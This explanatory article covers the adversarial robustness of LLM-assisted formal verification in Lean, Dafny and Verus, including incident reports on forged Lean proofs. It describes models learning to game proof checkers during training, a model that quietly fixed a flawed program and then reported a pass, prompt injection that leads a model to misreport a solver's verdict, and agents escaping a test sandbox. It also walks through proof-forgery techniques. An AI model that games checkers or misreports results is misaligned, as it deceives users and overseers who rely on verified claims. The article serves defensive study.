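# Adversarial robustness of LLM-assisted formal verification: how false results are accepted and what prevents it

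## How an LLM-assisted verification pipeline works and who might subvert it

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove a statement, often about a program, such as that it sorts every list correctly. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those that nobody thought to test. Amazon Web Services used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to rebuild its authorization engine and prove that the new engine kept the old one's behaviour (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*). Such projects have remained rare because formal verification takes much more human labour than ordinary programming.

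Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have reduced that effort. They write the program, the proof and sometimes the formal statement, and a separate tool checks the result. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often off-the-shelf models, given a formal specification, returned a program with an accepted proof. The rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean, on task sets that only partly overlap. Adversarial robustness concerns how far such an acceptance can be trusted when the source of the proof is careless or stands to gain from a false acceptance.

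### From request to report

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. No tool can check a program against that sentence, so someone must first write a specification, which is the formal statement of what the program has to satisfy. In Dafny the specification, the program and the proof sit in one file:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
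  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is a precondition that the list must not be empty. The two "ensures" lines are postconditions that no element exceeds the result and that the result is an element of the list. Both postconditions are necessary. Without the second, for example, a program could return a number larger than anything in the list and still satisfy the specification.

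The proof depends on the "invariant" lines. Each invariant holds before the loop starts, and each pass through the loop preserves it. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so the last two invariants become the two postconditions. The verifier checks this argument and returns a verdict, and a language model then describes the verdict to the user.

| Step | In the maximum task | Performed by |
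|---|---|---|
| Request | "Return the largest number" | The user |
| Specification | The "requires" and "ensures" lines | A language model or a person |
| Program and proof | The loop and its invariants | A language model |
| Check and verdict | Accepted, or an error message | A deterministic tool |
| Report | "The function is correct" | A language model or a fixed script |

Pipelines differ in who writes the specification. Bursuc and colleagues give the model a finished specification, while *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 programming challenges, treats writing the code, specification and proof as three linked tasks that a model may perform. Most pipelines also run in a loop. In Bursuc and colleagues' experiments, the model usually had five attempts per task and received the error messages after each failure. Their harness, the program that runs the experiment, also checked each answer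 for known ways of bypassing the verifier, including some they had found models using during the experiments.

Only the check carries a mathematical guarantee. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls this point the trust boundary: the checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, and people have to validate everything before and after it by other means. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides a similar pipeline into formalization, decision and narration. A language model performs formalization and narration, and both steps are random, so their output can vary from run to run.

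A reported result can also depend on ordinary software that runs after the proof checker. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) settled 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Lean checked 10,657 positive and 586,925 negative results, and programs outside Lean derived the rest from these. Bolan and colleagues point out that Lean could in principle check this derivation too, but for now the full count depends on those programs being correct.

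### Proof assistants and program verifiers

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a small program called the kernel checks a finished proof step by step. Bolan and colleagues describe Lean as a kernel, a rich language in which people write definitions and theorems, and a compiler that turns executable Lean code into C. An elaborator translates the rich language into the simpler terms that the kernel checks. Users rarely write those terms by hand and instead call tactics, which are programs that search for proof steps. A bug in a tactic does not endanger the result, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof whichever program built it.

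Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus normally produce no finished proof. According to the lecture notes *Automated verification with SMT*, Dafny converts code, specification and proof into one big formula, which a solver then tests. The conversion goes through Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. The solver is typically Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values can make a formula true. For the maximum task, one formula states that if `m` is at least as large as the first `i` elements before a pass through the loop, and the pass replaces `m` with the next element whenever that element is larger, then `m` is at least as large as the first `i + 1` elements afterwards. The solver looks for numbers that break this claim. If it reports that none exist, Dafny counts the claim as proved.

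The user of a program verifier usually has to trust both the solver's answer and the translation that produced the formula. According to Nezamabadi and colleagues, neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has a correctness proof, and researchers have found defects in both. Nezamabadi's team built versions with such proofs for part of the language. The compiler matters because a proof about the source code does not apply to a wrongly compiled program.

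The two families have begun to overlap. Slides from Lean (2026) present `grind`, a tactic modelled on SMT solvers that outputs ordinary Lean proofs for the kernel to check. This gives users much of a solver's automation without requiring them to trust the solver. The slides also list tools such as Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean for verification.

### Soundness, completeness and contradiction

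A checker is sound if it accepts only true claims, and complete if it accepts every true claim. A sound program verifier passes only programs that meet their specifications, and a complete one passes all such programs.

Practical verifiers are incomplete, so they can fail to verify a correct program. *Dafny*, a set of course slides by Norvell (2020), shows that the verification chain can end in yes, no or a time out. Without its third invariant, the slides' maximum program still works, but Dafny can no longer establish the second postcondition and reports an error. For many problems, no program can answer every case correctly. Bolan and colleagues note, for example, that whether one algebraic law implies another is undecidable in general. Checking a finished proof is much easier because the search is already done.

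Incompleteness wastes the user's time, but unsoundness is far worse because a single accepted contradiction makes every statement provable. Logicians call this principle *ex falso quodlibet*, "from falsehood, anything". For instance, a tool that has accepted both P and not-P can be used to prove that a function which always returns 0 finds the maximum of every list.

1. P holds (one half of the contradiction).
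2. P or Q holds, because P does.
3. P does not hold (the other half).
4. Q holds, because line 2 offers only two possibilities and line 3 excludes one.

These lines hold whatever Q is, so a flaw in an obscure part of the logic endangers even unrelated theorems. Proof assistants write the contradiction as the proposition `False`, and a defect that lets someone prove `False` without assumptions is a soundness bug.

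Even a sound checker will accept a proof of the conditional statement "if P then Q" for any Q when P is impossible. The proof assumes P, derives a contradiction from it, and then uses the four lines above to derive Q. If the precondition of `Max` required a list with fewer than zero elements, Dafny would accept any body for the method, including one that always returns 0. The specification would be vacuous, meaning that it is true only because no list could satisfy the precondition. Dafny would still reject any program that called the method, since no caller could meet the precondition, but a pipeline that checks only the method would report a success. Bolan and colleagues make the same distinction between a soundness bug, where the checker is at fault, and a proof that starts from contradictory assumptions, where the checker has worked correctly on a bad statement.

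### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a statement that the tool accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones, and an author may declare more. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that if a file contains an axiom asserting P, anyone can "prove" P by citing it. A false axiom does more damage because it makes a contradiction provable, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Automation can also introduce axioms. The Lean tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and records the outcome as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for an accepted result to be trustworthy.

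The word "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. For a Lean function `maxOf` that is meant to return the maximum, an unfinished theorem looks like this:

```
theorem maxOf_spec (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    maxOf xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ maxOf xs := by
  sorry
```

Lean provisionally accepts a theorem whose proof contains the placeholder "sorry" and prints a warning, so the author can work on other parts before filling the gap. Internally, Lean turns the placeholder into an axiom. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that the editor shows blue double check marks next to a proved theorem even when an earlier result it relies on contains "sorry". The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through other results.

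The Verus counterpart is `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier assume a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction (*ex falso*), so everything after that line passes. Bursuc and colleagues use both placeholders to mark the holes that a model must fill, so their harness must ensure that no placeholder remains in the answer.

### Four sources of trouble

The Lean manual divides proofs into honest ones, whose authors want a valid proof but may make mistakes, and malicious ones, whose code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a prudent default, but it groups together dangers that have different causes and need different defences.

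Honest model error is the mildest threat. A model misremembers a lemma, skips a case or writes an invariant that does not hold, and the checker rejects the attempt. Checkers catch these mistakes very reliably because people built them to do so and because honest mistakes have no tendency to hit defects in the checker. However, a checker does not check whether the formal statement matches the original request. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes giving an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately flawed sorting program and asking for a test. The model wrote the test, but it also corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass. A prover can likewise replace `Max` with a simpler function, prove that function correct and present the result as the answer to the original request.

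A model optimised against the checker is harder to contain. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward is acceptance by the checker, training favours any output the checker accepts, valid or not, so the model can learn to submit false proofs without intending to deceive. GasStationManager (2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker.

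Suppose, for illustration, that one wrong proof in a million triggers a flaw. A person who submits a hundred wrong proofs will almost certainly not trigger it, but a training run that produces ten million will trigger it about ten times, and training will reinforce the behaviour each time. If the statement to be proved is false, every accepted proof of it is an exploit, since no genuine proof exists.

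Even specialists who expect models to cheat disagree about how far this will go. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two authors on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Lean's strictest recommended check and then withstand expert scrutiny for at least 48 hours. Max bets that it will because, in his view, reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Thomas, who writes metaprograms (code that runs inside Lean and builds or alters proofs), bets against it because exploits tend to be brittle and an investigator can inspect a suspicious proof in many independent ways. His argument is a good one for a famous theorem that experts are eager to examine, but it is less reassuring for a training run, where nobody reads the millions of proofs that earn rewards.

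A malicious author of proofs or libraries can attack the software around the kernel instead of the kernel's logic. Lean lets authors invent notation, write their own tactics and run arbitrary code while a file is being processed. These features are useful to mathematicians, but they also let an imported file change what the word "theorem" does or tamper with the Lean installation on disk. When Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in July 2026, they wrote in the release note, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), that a malicious metaprogram running alongside the kernel already had "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted.

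For such cases, the manual recommends a stricter procedure. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a tool named comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation before re-checking it. An earlier version of the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* reserved this procedure for high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces and prize competitions. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to the list.

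The last kind of attacker is a third party who writes neither the program nor the proof, but plants text where the language model will read it. In Huang and Deng's threat model, the attacker cannot alter the solver, its verdict, the checker or the model's weights, but does control some untrusted material, such as a retrieved document or a note beside the formula. The attacker uses this material to make the model report the opposite of what the solver found. For the maximum task, a comment in a downloaded file could lead the model to tell the user that a failed check had succeeded. Planted text could also influence a model while it writes the specification, though Huang and Deng's attack does not include that step. A better kernel or solver does not protect against either attack, because a certificate covers only the formula, not what the user is told.

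## What logic and checker design can guarantee

An accepted proof supports a conditional conclusion. Let T be the logic that the checker implements, together with every axiom the file declares. When the checker accepts a proof of a formal statement, the statement is true if three conditions hold:

1. T is consistent, which means that it does not prove a contradiction. For some statements T must also be sound, which means that everything it proves is true.
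2. The checker implements T correctly, so it accepts a proof only if the statement really follows from T's axioms by T's rules.
3. The compiler, operating system and hardware run the checker as its source code prescribes.

None of these conditions concerns who wrote the proof. Kang and Kim (2026) make this precise for language models in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. They describe a loop in which a statistical proposer suggests candidates and a deductive verifier tests each one, and they prove that every "yes" from the loop is correct, however bad the proposer is. But if a computable rule determines when the loop stops searching, the loop answers "no" on infinitely many statements that have proofs. A better proposer finds more proofs within a given budget but cannot remove this limit.

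Their result assumes a correct verifier. If the checker has a defect, a better proposer also finds the exploit sooner.

The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, rely on a weaker version of condition 2. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumption that the prover "checks this particular proof correctly", so a prover defect that the seL4 proofs never trigger would not invalidate them. This weaker condition is enough when the people writing the proofs are honest. But an adversary chooses which proof the prover checks, so a user facing an adversary needs the prover to check every proof correctly.

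### When consistency is enough

Whether T has to be sound or merely consistent depends on the form of the statement. A Π1 statement has the form "every case passes this test", where a program can run the test on any single case in finite time. One counterexample refutes it, but no finite list of passed cases proves it. Kang and Kim show that program safety has this form, since it means that for every input and every number of steps, running the program on that input for that many steps does not violate the specification. A Σ1 statement, such as "this formula has a proof", has the form "some case passes this test", and one example proves it.

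For a Π1 statement, consistency is enough. Suppose that T proves a program safe although the program is unsafe.

1. Some input makes the program violate its specification after a finite number of steps.
2. Anyone can confirm the violation by running the program for that many steps. T contains enough arithmetic to prove the outcome of any such finite computation, so T proves that the violation occurs.
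3. T now proves both that the program is safe and that it is not, so T is inconsistent.

Termination has a different form. "`Max` returns an answer for every list" means that for every list, the program stops after some finite number of steps. If the program runs forever on one list, running it for any finite number of steps can't show this, so step 2 of the argument fails.

A consistent logic can prove a false claim of termination. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent logic T with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so T remains consistent when the axiom "T is inconsistent" is added. The extended logic proves that a program searching T's derivations for a contradiction will eventually stop, and a verifier built on this logic would certify the program as terminating. The program actually runs forever, because T is consistent and there is no contradiction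 to find.

A programmer can avoid the stronger requirement by proving an explicit time limit. The statement "`Max` stops within 100 steps per list element" is Π1 again, because a finite run can refute it.

*Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, describes a theorem with an accepted proof as true "relative to the consistency of the system". Assuming consistency is enough for safety statements, but for termination and many theorems of ordinary mathematics, the user has to assume more than consistency.

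### Gödel's limit

"T is consistent" is a Π1 statement, since it means that no derivation in T ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, T cannot prove it, so a proof assistant cannot certify its own logic. Such a proof would give no assurance anyway, since an inconsistent logic could also prove its own consistency.

A stronger logic can prove T consistent, but then the consistency of the stronger logic is in question. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light, a small proof assistant for higher-order logic, to verify itself. He could not prove HOL Light's logic consistent within that same logic, so he proved two similar results. With an extra axiom about sets, HOL Light proves ordinary higher-order logic consistent. Without the extra axiom, it proves the consistency of a weaker logic that lacks the axiom of infinity.

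Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that his earlier work proved Lean's logic consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the existence of any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The proof does not directly cover Lean 4, whose developers added features that change the theory, though other work covers some of those features.

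Kang and Kim explain that proofs in T help users even though the regress never ends. They replace the separate unproved Π1 statements that each program is safe with a single unproved Π1 statement that T is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century. The seL4 developers similarly argue that an inconsistency in higher-order logic would be a much bigger problem for mathematics than the failure of one operating system kernel. An attacker is therefore far more likely to find an exploitable flaw in the checker's code than in a well-studied logic.

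A proof assistant can help determine whether that code follows T's rules. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because whether a program follows the rules is a separate question from whether the rules are consistent.

### Two small-kernel designs

The simplest defence against defects in the checker is to keep it small. Robin Milner and colleagues developed the LCF approach in the 1970s for a prover called Logic for Computable Functions. Theorems have their own data type in the programming language, and only the kernel can create values of that type. A simplified kernel interface looks like this:

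```
type thm
val assume       : term -> thm
    (* from a formula P, make the theorem "P follows from P" *)
val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm
    (* from "P implies Q" and P, make the theorem Q *)
```

A tactic can search for a proof in any way, but it can obtain a `thm` only by calling these functions. In this way, the programming language's type checker enforces the logic. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), HOL Light's kernel has just a few hundred lines of code, and experts generally consider the system extremely unlikely to produce a false theorem.

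The protection depends on the language around the kernel. HOL Light runs in OCaml, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two gaps there. A mechanism called "object magic" defeats the type system, and mutable strings let a program edit a finished theorem so that it states something else. A HOL Light proof is an OCaml program that runs in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious author could exploit both gaps, though an honest user would not.

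The other design goes back to N. G. de Bruijn's Automath project of the late 1960s. A prover meets the de Bruijn criterion if it outputs complete proofs that a simple, separate program can check. The user can check the proof on another machine after the prover has finished. However, someone has to store the whole proof, whereas an LCF kernel can discard each step after performing it.

Robert Pollack's *How to believe a machine-checked proof* (1998) makes the same distinction as the trust boundary of Ammanamanchi and colleagues. A simple independent checker can determine whether the file contains a derivation in the stated logic, but only people who read the definitions can tell what the theorem means.

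In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof means type-checking a program. Lean meets the de Bruijn criterion because it stores the finished proof, which other programs can check again. Carneiro points out that even rerunning Lean's own kernel is useful, because it catches code that added a theorem without having the kernel check it. The comparator tool also relies on this separation between producing a proof and checking it.

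Keeping a kernel small is hard when users want speed. Carneiro recounts that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. The Lean 4 developers kept the C++ kernel but extended it for performance, adding fast arithmetic on large numbers, direct support for nested inductive types (data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that stores its subtrees in a list) and other features. These changes introduced some soundness bugs.

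### Verified checkers

A stronger defence is to prove the checker correct. Candle, MetaRocq and Lean4Lean are three such projects, and their proofs cover very different amounts.

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML with a formal semantics and a verified compiler. *Candle* (2025), by Abrahamsson, Kumar, Myreen and Sewell, presents a proof that every fact exported by the program's machine code is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the kernel, the compiler and the language around them, so it also rules out tricks such as object magic.

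The theorem has its own assumptions. The Candle team proved it in another proof assistant, HOL4, so readers have to trust HOL4's check of the proof. The definition of "valid" depends on a specification of set theory, as expected from Gödel's limit. The processor also has to behave as the formal model describes.

CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the theorem counts output as exported only if it is sent on a special channel that the kernel controls. To get the guarantee, a user has to call a kernel function that prints the theorem with its logical context. By default this channel leads to the ordinary terminal output, where a malicious script could print a line that merely looks like a theorem. A user who checks untrusted scripts should therefore send the kernel's output elsewhere, which requires a small change to a C file and a rebuild.

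MetaRocq is a type checker for Rocq that its developers wrote and verified in Rocq. According to Carneiro, they have proved it correct and complete, so it accepts exactly the well-typed terms of the logic it covers. Their proof assumes that computation in the logic always terminates. Rocq cannot prove this, because its own consistency would follow. The proof also assumes the correctness of the guard checker, which decides whether a recursive definition is safe and has been a source of soundness bugs in Rocq. MetaRocq lacks some of Rocq's features and cannot yet check its standard library. Work on MetaRocq has nevertheless exposed a bug in the production system.

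Carneiro took the opposite approach with Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean that he wrote in Lean. He first matched the features of Lean's C++ kernel and left most of the proofs for later. Lean4Lean took 58.8 minutes to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the packages it depends on, compared with 44.5 minutes for the C++ kernel.

Carneiro has verified the main body of Lean4Lean's type checker. For example, if the checker reports that two well-typed expressions are equal, then Lean's rules really make them equal. Four parts remain unfinished:

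- the treatment of inductive types and of projections, which extract a field from a structure;
- several properties of Lean's typing rules, which Carneiro had to downgrade from theorems to conjectures after finding an error in his earlier proof;
- an experimental algorithm for comparing universe levels, which keep Lean's types in a hierarchy;
- the function that adds a new definition or theorem to the collection already accepted.

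Carneiro calls the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use the kernel without that function. The gap in inductive types also matters in practice. The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 exploited the real kernel's handling of nested inductive types, according to the post-mortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Even a complete proof would depend on the consistency of Lean's logic.

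The unfinished verification has already exposed one soundness bug. Lean stores a packed summary with each expression, which records, among other things, whether the expression contains variables. While trying to prove this summary correct, Carneiro asked what would happen if one of its fields overflowed. An expression nested 2^24 (about 17 million) levels deep triggered the overflow. The code printed an error but continued with the value zero, which meant that the expression had no variables, and Lean could then treat two different expressions as equal. The developers changed the code to crash on overflow. Carneiro's proof still relies on an assumption about this summary that he calls unsound, because the definition visible to Lean's logic does not match the intended one.

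### Certificates from solvers

Automated solvers are too large and change too quickly to be verified, but their developers can make them output certificates that a much simpler program checks.

The method is most mature for SAT solvers, which decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula. If such values exist, they are their own certificate. Program verifiers need the opposite answer, that no values break the claim, and this requires a derivation. Take a formula that consists of four conditions, or clauses:

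1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

No values of a and b satisfy all four clauses. A certificate in the DRAT format lists new clauses that lead to a contradiction, here "a" and then the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check "a", the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so a must be true. But when a is true, clauses 3 and 4 also require b to be both true and false, so the checker can accept the empty clause.

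DRAT also allows steps that do not follow logically from earlier clauses but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It lets the solver mark clauses for deletion, so the checker has fewer to track.

A DRAT checker must search for the earlier clauses that justify each step. The LRAT format lists them, for instance recording that "a" follows from clauses 1 and 2. The checker then needs no search and becomes so simple that several groups have proved LRAT checkers correct. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic uses this method for statements about fixed-width machine integers. It calls an external SAT solver and checks the LRAT certificate with a checker verified in Lean. Like `native_decide`, the tactic normally adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

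SMT solvers are harder to certify because they combine SAT solving with reasoning about arithmetic, arrays and "for all" statements, and they simplify a formula heavily before they start. A certificate has to justify all of these steps. The solvers cvc5 and veriT can write proofs in the Alethe format, which a separate checker, Carcara, can read, and cvc5 also has its own format. No format is yet as standard for SMT as DRAT is for SAT.

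Dafny and Verus normally run without proof certificates. Both use Z3 by default, and Z3's proofs use their own format and often record a complicated simplification as a single step without justification. Producing and checking proofs would also slow down tools that programmers run after every edit.

A certificate would cover only the formula the solver received, not Dafny's translation of the program into that formula. Nezamabadi and colleagues address this gap with a verified formula generator.

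### Several checkers

A pipeline can also run several independently written checkers and accept a proof only if all of them do. This helps less if the checkers fail for the same reasons.

Suppose, for illustration, that each checker wrongly accepts one in 10,000 randomly chosen wrong proofs. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that all of them accept a given wrong proof is 1/10,000 raised to the power of the number of checkers. The table compares this with the case where 5% of each checker's failures have a common cause that affects every checker.

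| Number of checkers | Independent failures | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 200,000 |

As checkers are added, the shared failures soon account for most false acceptances. A second checker reduces the risk by a factor of 20, but a third reduces it almost no further. If a training run submits ten million random wrong proofs to two checkers, the expected number of false acceptances is 0.1 if the checkers fail independently, but about 50 with the shared failures.

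Shared causes of error between checkers are easy to find in practice. Lean4Lean closely mirrors the C++ kernel, performing the same operations in the same order, and Carneiro notes that most bugs and peculiarities he found in Lean4Lean also exist in the C++ kernel. The two programs also share the data structure that represents expressions. This similarity helps verification, because a proof about Lean4Lean is also evidence about the C++ code. But it makes Lean4Lean less useful as a second check than a checker written only from the logic's rules. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, at least avoids the shared data structure.

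These calculations assume that wrong proofs arrive at random. The failure rates hardly matter against an adversary who searches for a particular wrong proof. An attacker who faces three checkers needs only one wrong proof that all three accept. An attacker who can find such a proof will succeed every time, however rarely one would arise at random, but no number of attempts will succeed if none exists.

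Adding a checker can still help, because it can shrink the set of wrong proofs that all the checkers accept and can never enlarge it. Two checkers with unrelated bugs may have no such proofs in common. Putting an exploit for each into one file does not normally help the attacker, because each checker rejects the part that targets the other. But testing cannot show that the set is empty, because "no wrong proof passes all the checkers" is another Π1 statement, which one counterexample can refute but only a proof can establish.

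If one checker is proven to reject every invalid proof, no invalid proof can pass all the checkers, whatever bugs the others contain. Unverified checkers cannot provide this assurance, however many are used, but it is reasonable to use several while the verification of Lean4Lean remains incomplete.

### Risk across the whole pipeline

Kang and Kim list four conditions for a proof of safety to make a deployed system safe. The checker must be correct, the logic must be consistent, the mathematical definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the formal model must fit the real system. A pipeline that uses a language model to describe the result has to meet a further condition, that the description matches the verdict. With the checker and its logic counted together, a reported success can mislead the user in four ways:

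- **Checker error:** the tool accepts a false formal statement.
- **Wrong statement:** the formal statement is true but does not express the request.
- **False assumption about the environment:** the program satisfies its specification in the model but not where it runs.
- **Misreported verdict:** the user hears something other than what the tool found.

Kang and Kim illustrate the environmental condition with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Tests of the environment treated its package registry only as a channel for fetching software, but the deployed registry could also send requests to other servers, and the agents escaped through it. A proof that the environment was safe under this simpler model of the registry would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the escape.

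The probability that at least one of the four failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are related:

```
P(misleading success) ≤ P(checker error) + P(wrong statement)
                        + P(false assumption) + P(misreported verdict)
```

Suppose, again for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.0001%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%, which gives a bound of about 6.1%. Making the checker a thousand times more reliable would barely change the bound, while halving the rate of wrong statements would lower it to about 3.6%. For honest work, this suggests putting effort into reducing the largest term.

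Error probabilities are not fixed when an adversary chooses the proofs. A checker error rate of one in a million describes some population of ordinary proofs, and an attacker does not draw from that population. Even at that rate, an attacker who can retry without limit can get a false result accepted by random search. Once the attacker has found a working exploit, each further attempt has a close to 100% chance of success until someone repairs the defect.

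The terms also change with the defence. If the developers strengthen the kernel, an attacker can instead target the specification or the text that the reporting model reads. The inequality still holds for any particular attack, but a guarantee against all attacks has to use the largest value that each term can reach under any strategy available to the attacker. If any of these values is 100%, the bound rules nothing out.

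## Incident reports: forged proofs that avoid the kernel's logic

Lean's kernel can check only what it receives. Code that an author runs inside Lean can change the meaning of a theorem, record a result the kernel has not checked, or send the kernel corrupted data. In each incident below, Lean accepted an invalid proof even though nobody had found an error in its logical rules.

### How a file can look proved

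The blue double check marks in Lean's editor mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem beside them. The Lean Language Reference adds that this acceptance is relative to the syntax, definitions and axioms in the file and in everything it imports. An author can interfere with all of these.

The simplest trick is to declare a false axiom, perhaps in a distant import, and derive the theorem from it.

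An author can also change what the statement means. When Lean's elaborator reads "+", it looks up an instance, a declaration that assigns an addition function to a given type. In the discussion that Limperg (2023) opened with *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, Eric Wieser described how to "prove" 2 + 2 = 5 by hiding an instance somewhere in a million lines of code that makes every sum of natural numbers equal to 5. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was not very worried about misleading notation, because the statement of a result such as Fermat's Last Theorem is short and a reader can inspect it without reading the proof. Wieser replied that the chain of instances behind a statement often runs to thousands of lines. Buzzard's answer works for a theorem about whole numbers, but much less well for one that uses many layers of library definitions.

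Limperg's own example altered the environment, which is Lean's record of the definitions and theorems it has accepted, and left the statement unchanged. His short metaprogram inserted a theorem named `falso`, whose statement was `False`, directly into this record. Lean assumes that the kernel has already checked everything in the environment, so later proofs could cite `falso`. The command `#print axioms` listed no axioms for these proofs.

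Lean 3 did not allow this, because its environment was a C++ object that users could change only through a fixed interface. In Lean 4 the environment is an ordinary Lean value, and a metaprogram can build one with any contents. Arthur Adjedj proposed that users should be able to add declarations only through the function that sends them to the kernel. Wieser pointed out that the unchecked route has a legitimate use, since it lets Lean reload a library without rechecking it. Mario Carneiro, who had known about the trick for some time, considered it inherent to Lean 4's architecture.

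There are other ways to get the same result. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss listed the exploits that the Lean community had discussed since 2023. One uses `debug.skipKernelTC`, an option that turns off the kernel's check and leaves only the elaborator's, which is more likely to contain bugs.

### Native evaluation

`native_decide` runs a test as compiled code, which is much faster than having the kernel evaluate it step by step. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so the result depends on the compiled program agreeing with the definitions in Lean's logic.

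A single disagreement between a function's logical definition and its compiled code is enough to prove `False`. If a function returns 0 by its definition but 1 when compiled and run, an author can prove by ordinary means that the answer is 0 and by `native_decide` that it is 1, which is a contradiction. A compiler bug can cause such a disagreement. So can the annotation `implemented_by`, which library authors use to make programs faster by telling the compiler to run a different function in place of the one the logic describes. The Lean manual warns that general use of native evaluation adds every such replacement in every library to the trusted base.

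Native evaluation once made it possible to prove a contradiction without `#print axioms` listing any axioms. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) defined a function that read a random byte and returned true or false depending on its value. The function had one fixed value in the logic, but each native evaluation read a new byte. In about one attempt in four, the first evaluation returned false and the second returned true, and these two results gave the contradiction.

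Lean's developers responded by making every native evaluation depend on an axiom named `trustCompiler`. The first version asserted `False`, so anyone could cite it to prove anything. Carneiro soon said that "the robots have discovered that this axiom is very effective", and Scott Morrison replaced it with a true statement that served only as a label.

The label showed that a proof relied on compiled code, but not which calculations it relied on. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a more precise method, which Lean adopted in version 4.29. The tactic runs the calculation and, if the answer is true, adds a separate axiom asserting that result. A reviewer can click the axiom's name to jump to the tactic that added it.

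### The string-slicing forgery of September 2026

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem forged in this way. The forgery fitted into a screenshot, while the formalization Anthropic had announced took 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits' researchers found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review, according to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

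The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that extracts part of a string. The forged proof used it to extract one byte at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the string. The function's logical definition gives the empty string in this case, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, `native_decide` proved that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

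The forgery did not exploit the kernel, as Trail of Bits stress. Their post shows that `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and a fourth, whose name shows that `native_decide` created it. A user who runs this command and knows which axioms to expect will reject the proof. Trail of Bits mention no other check that catches it, but SafeVerify and Comparator, which compare a submission with a trusted statement, reject proofs that use axioms outside a permitted list. If that list contains only the standard axioms, both should reject this proof too.

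The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A developer proposed a fix for its memory-safety aspect about 90 minutes after the report, and the Lean team merged it about three hours after the report. Removing the disagreement between the two definitions took five days. Such bugs are not rare. When cmlsharp (2025) reported another in December 2025, Wieser renamed the discussion to attract less attention, commenting that `native_decide` was "well-known to have soundness bugs".

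### Checking the stored proof again

The Lean manual arranges its recommended checks in order of increasing strictness. After the check marks comes `#print axioms`, which should list nothing beyond three standard axioms:

- `propext`, which makes logically equivalent propositions equal;
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any non-empty type;
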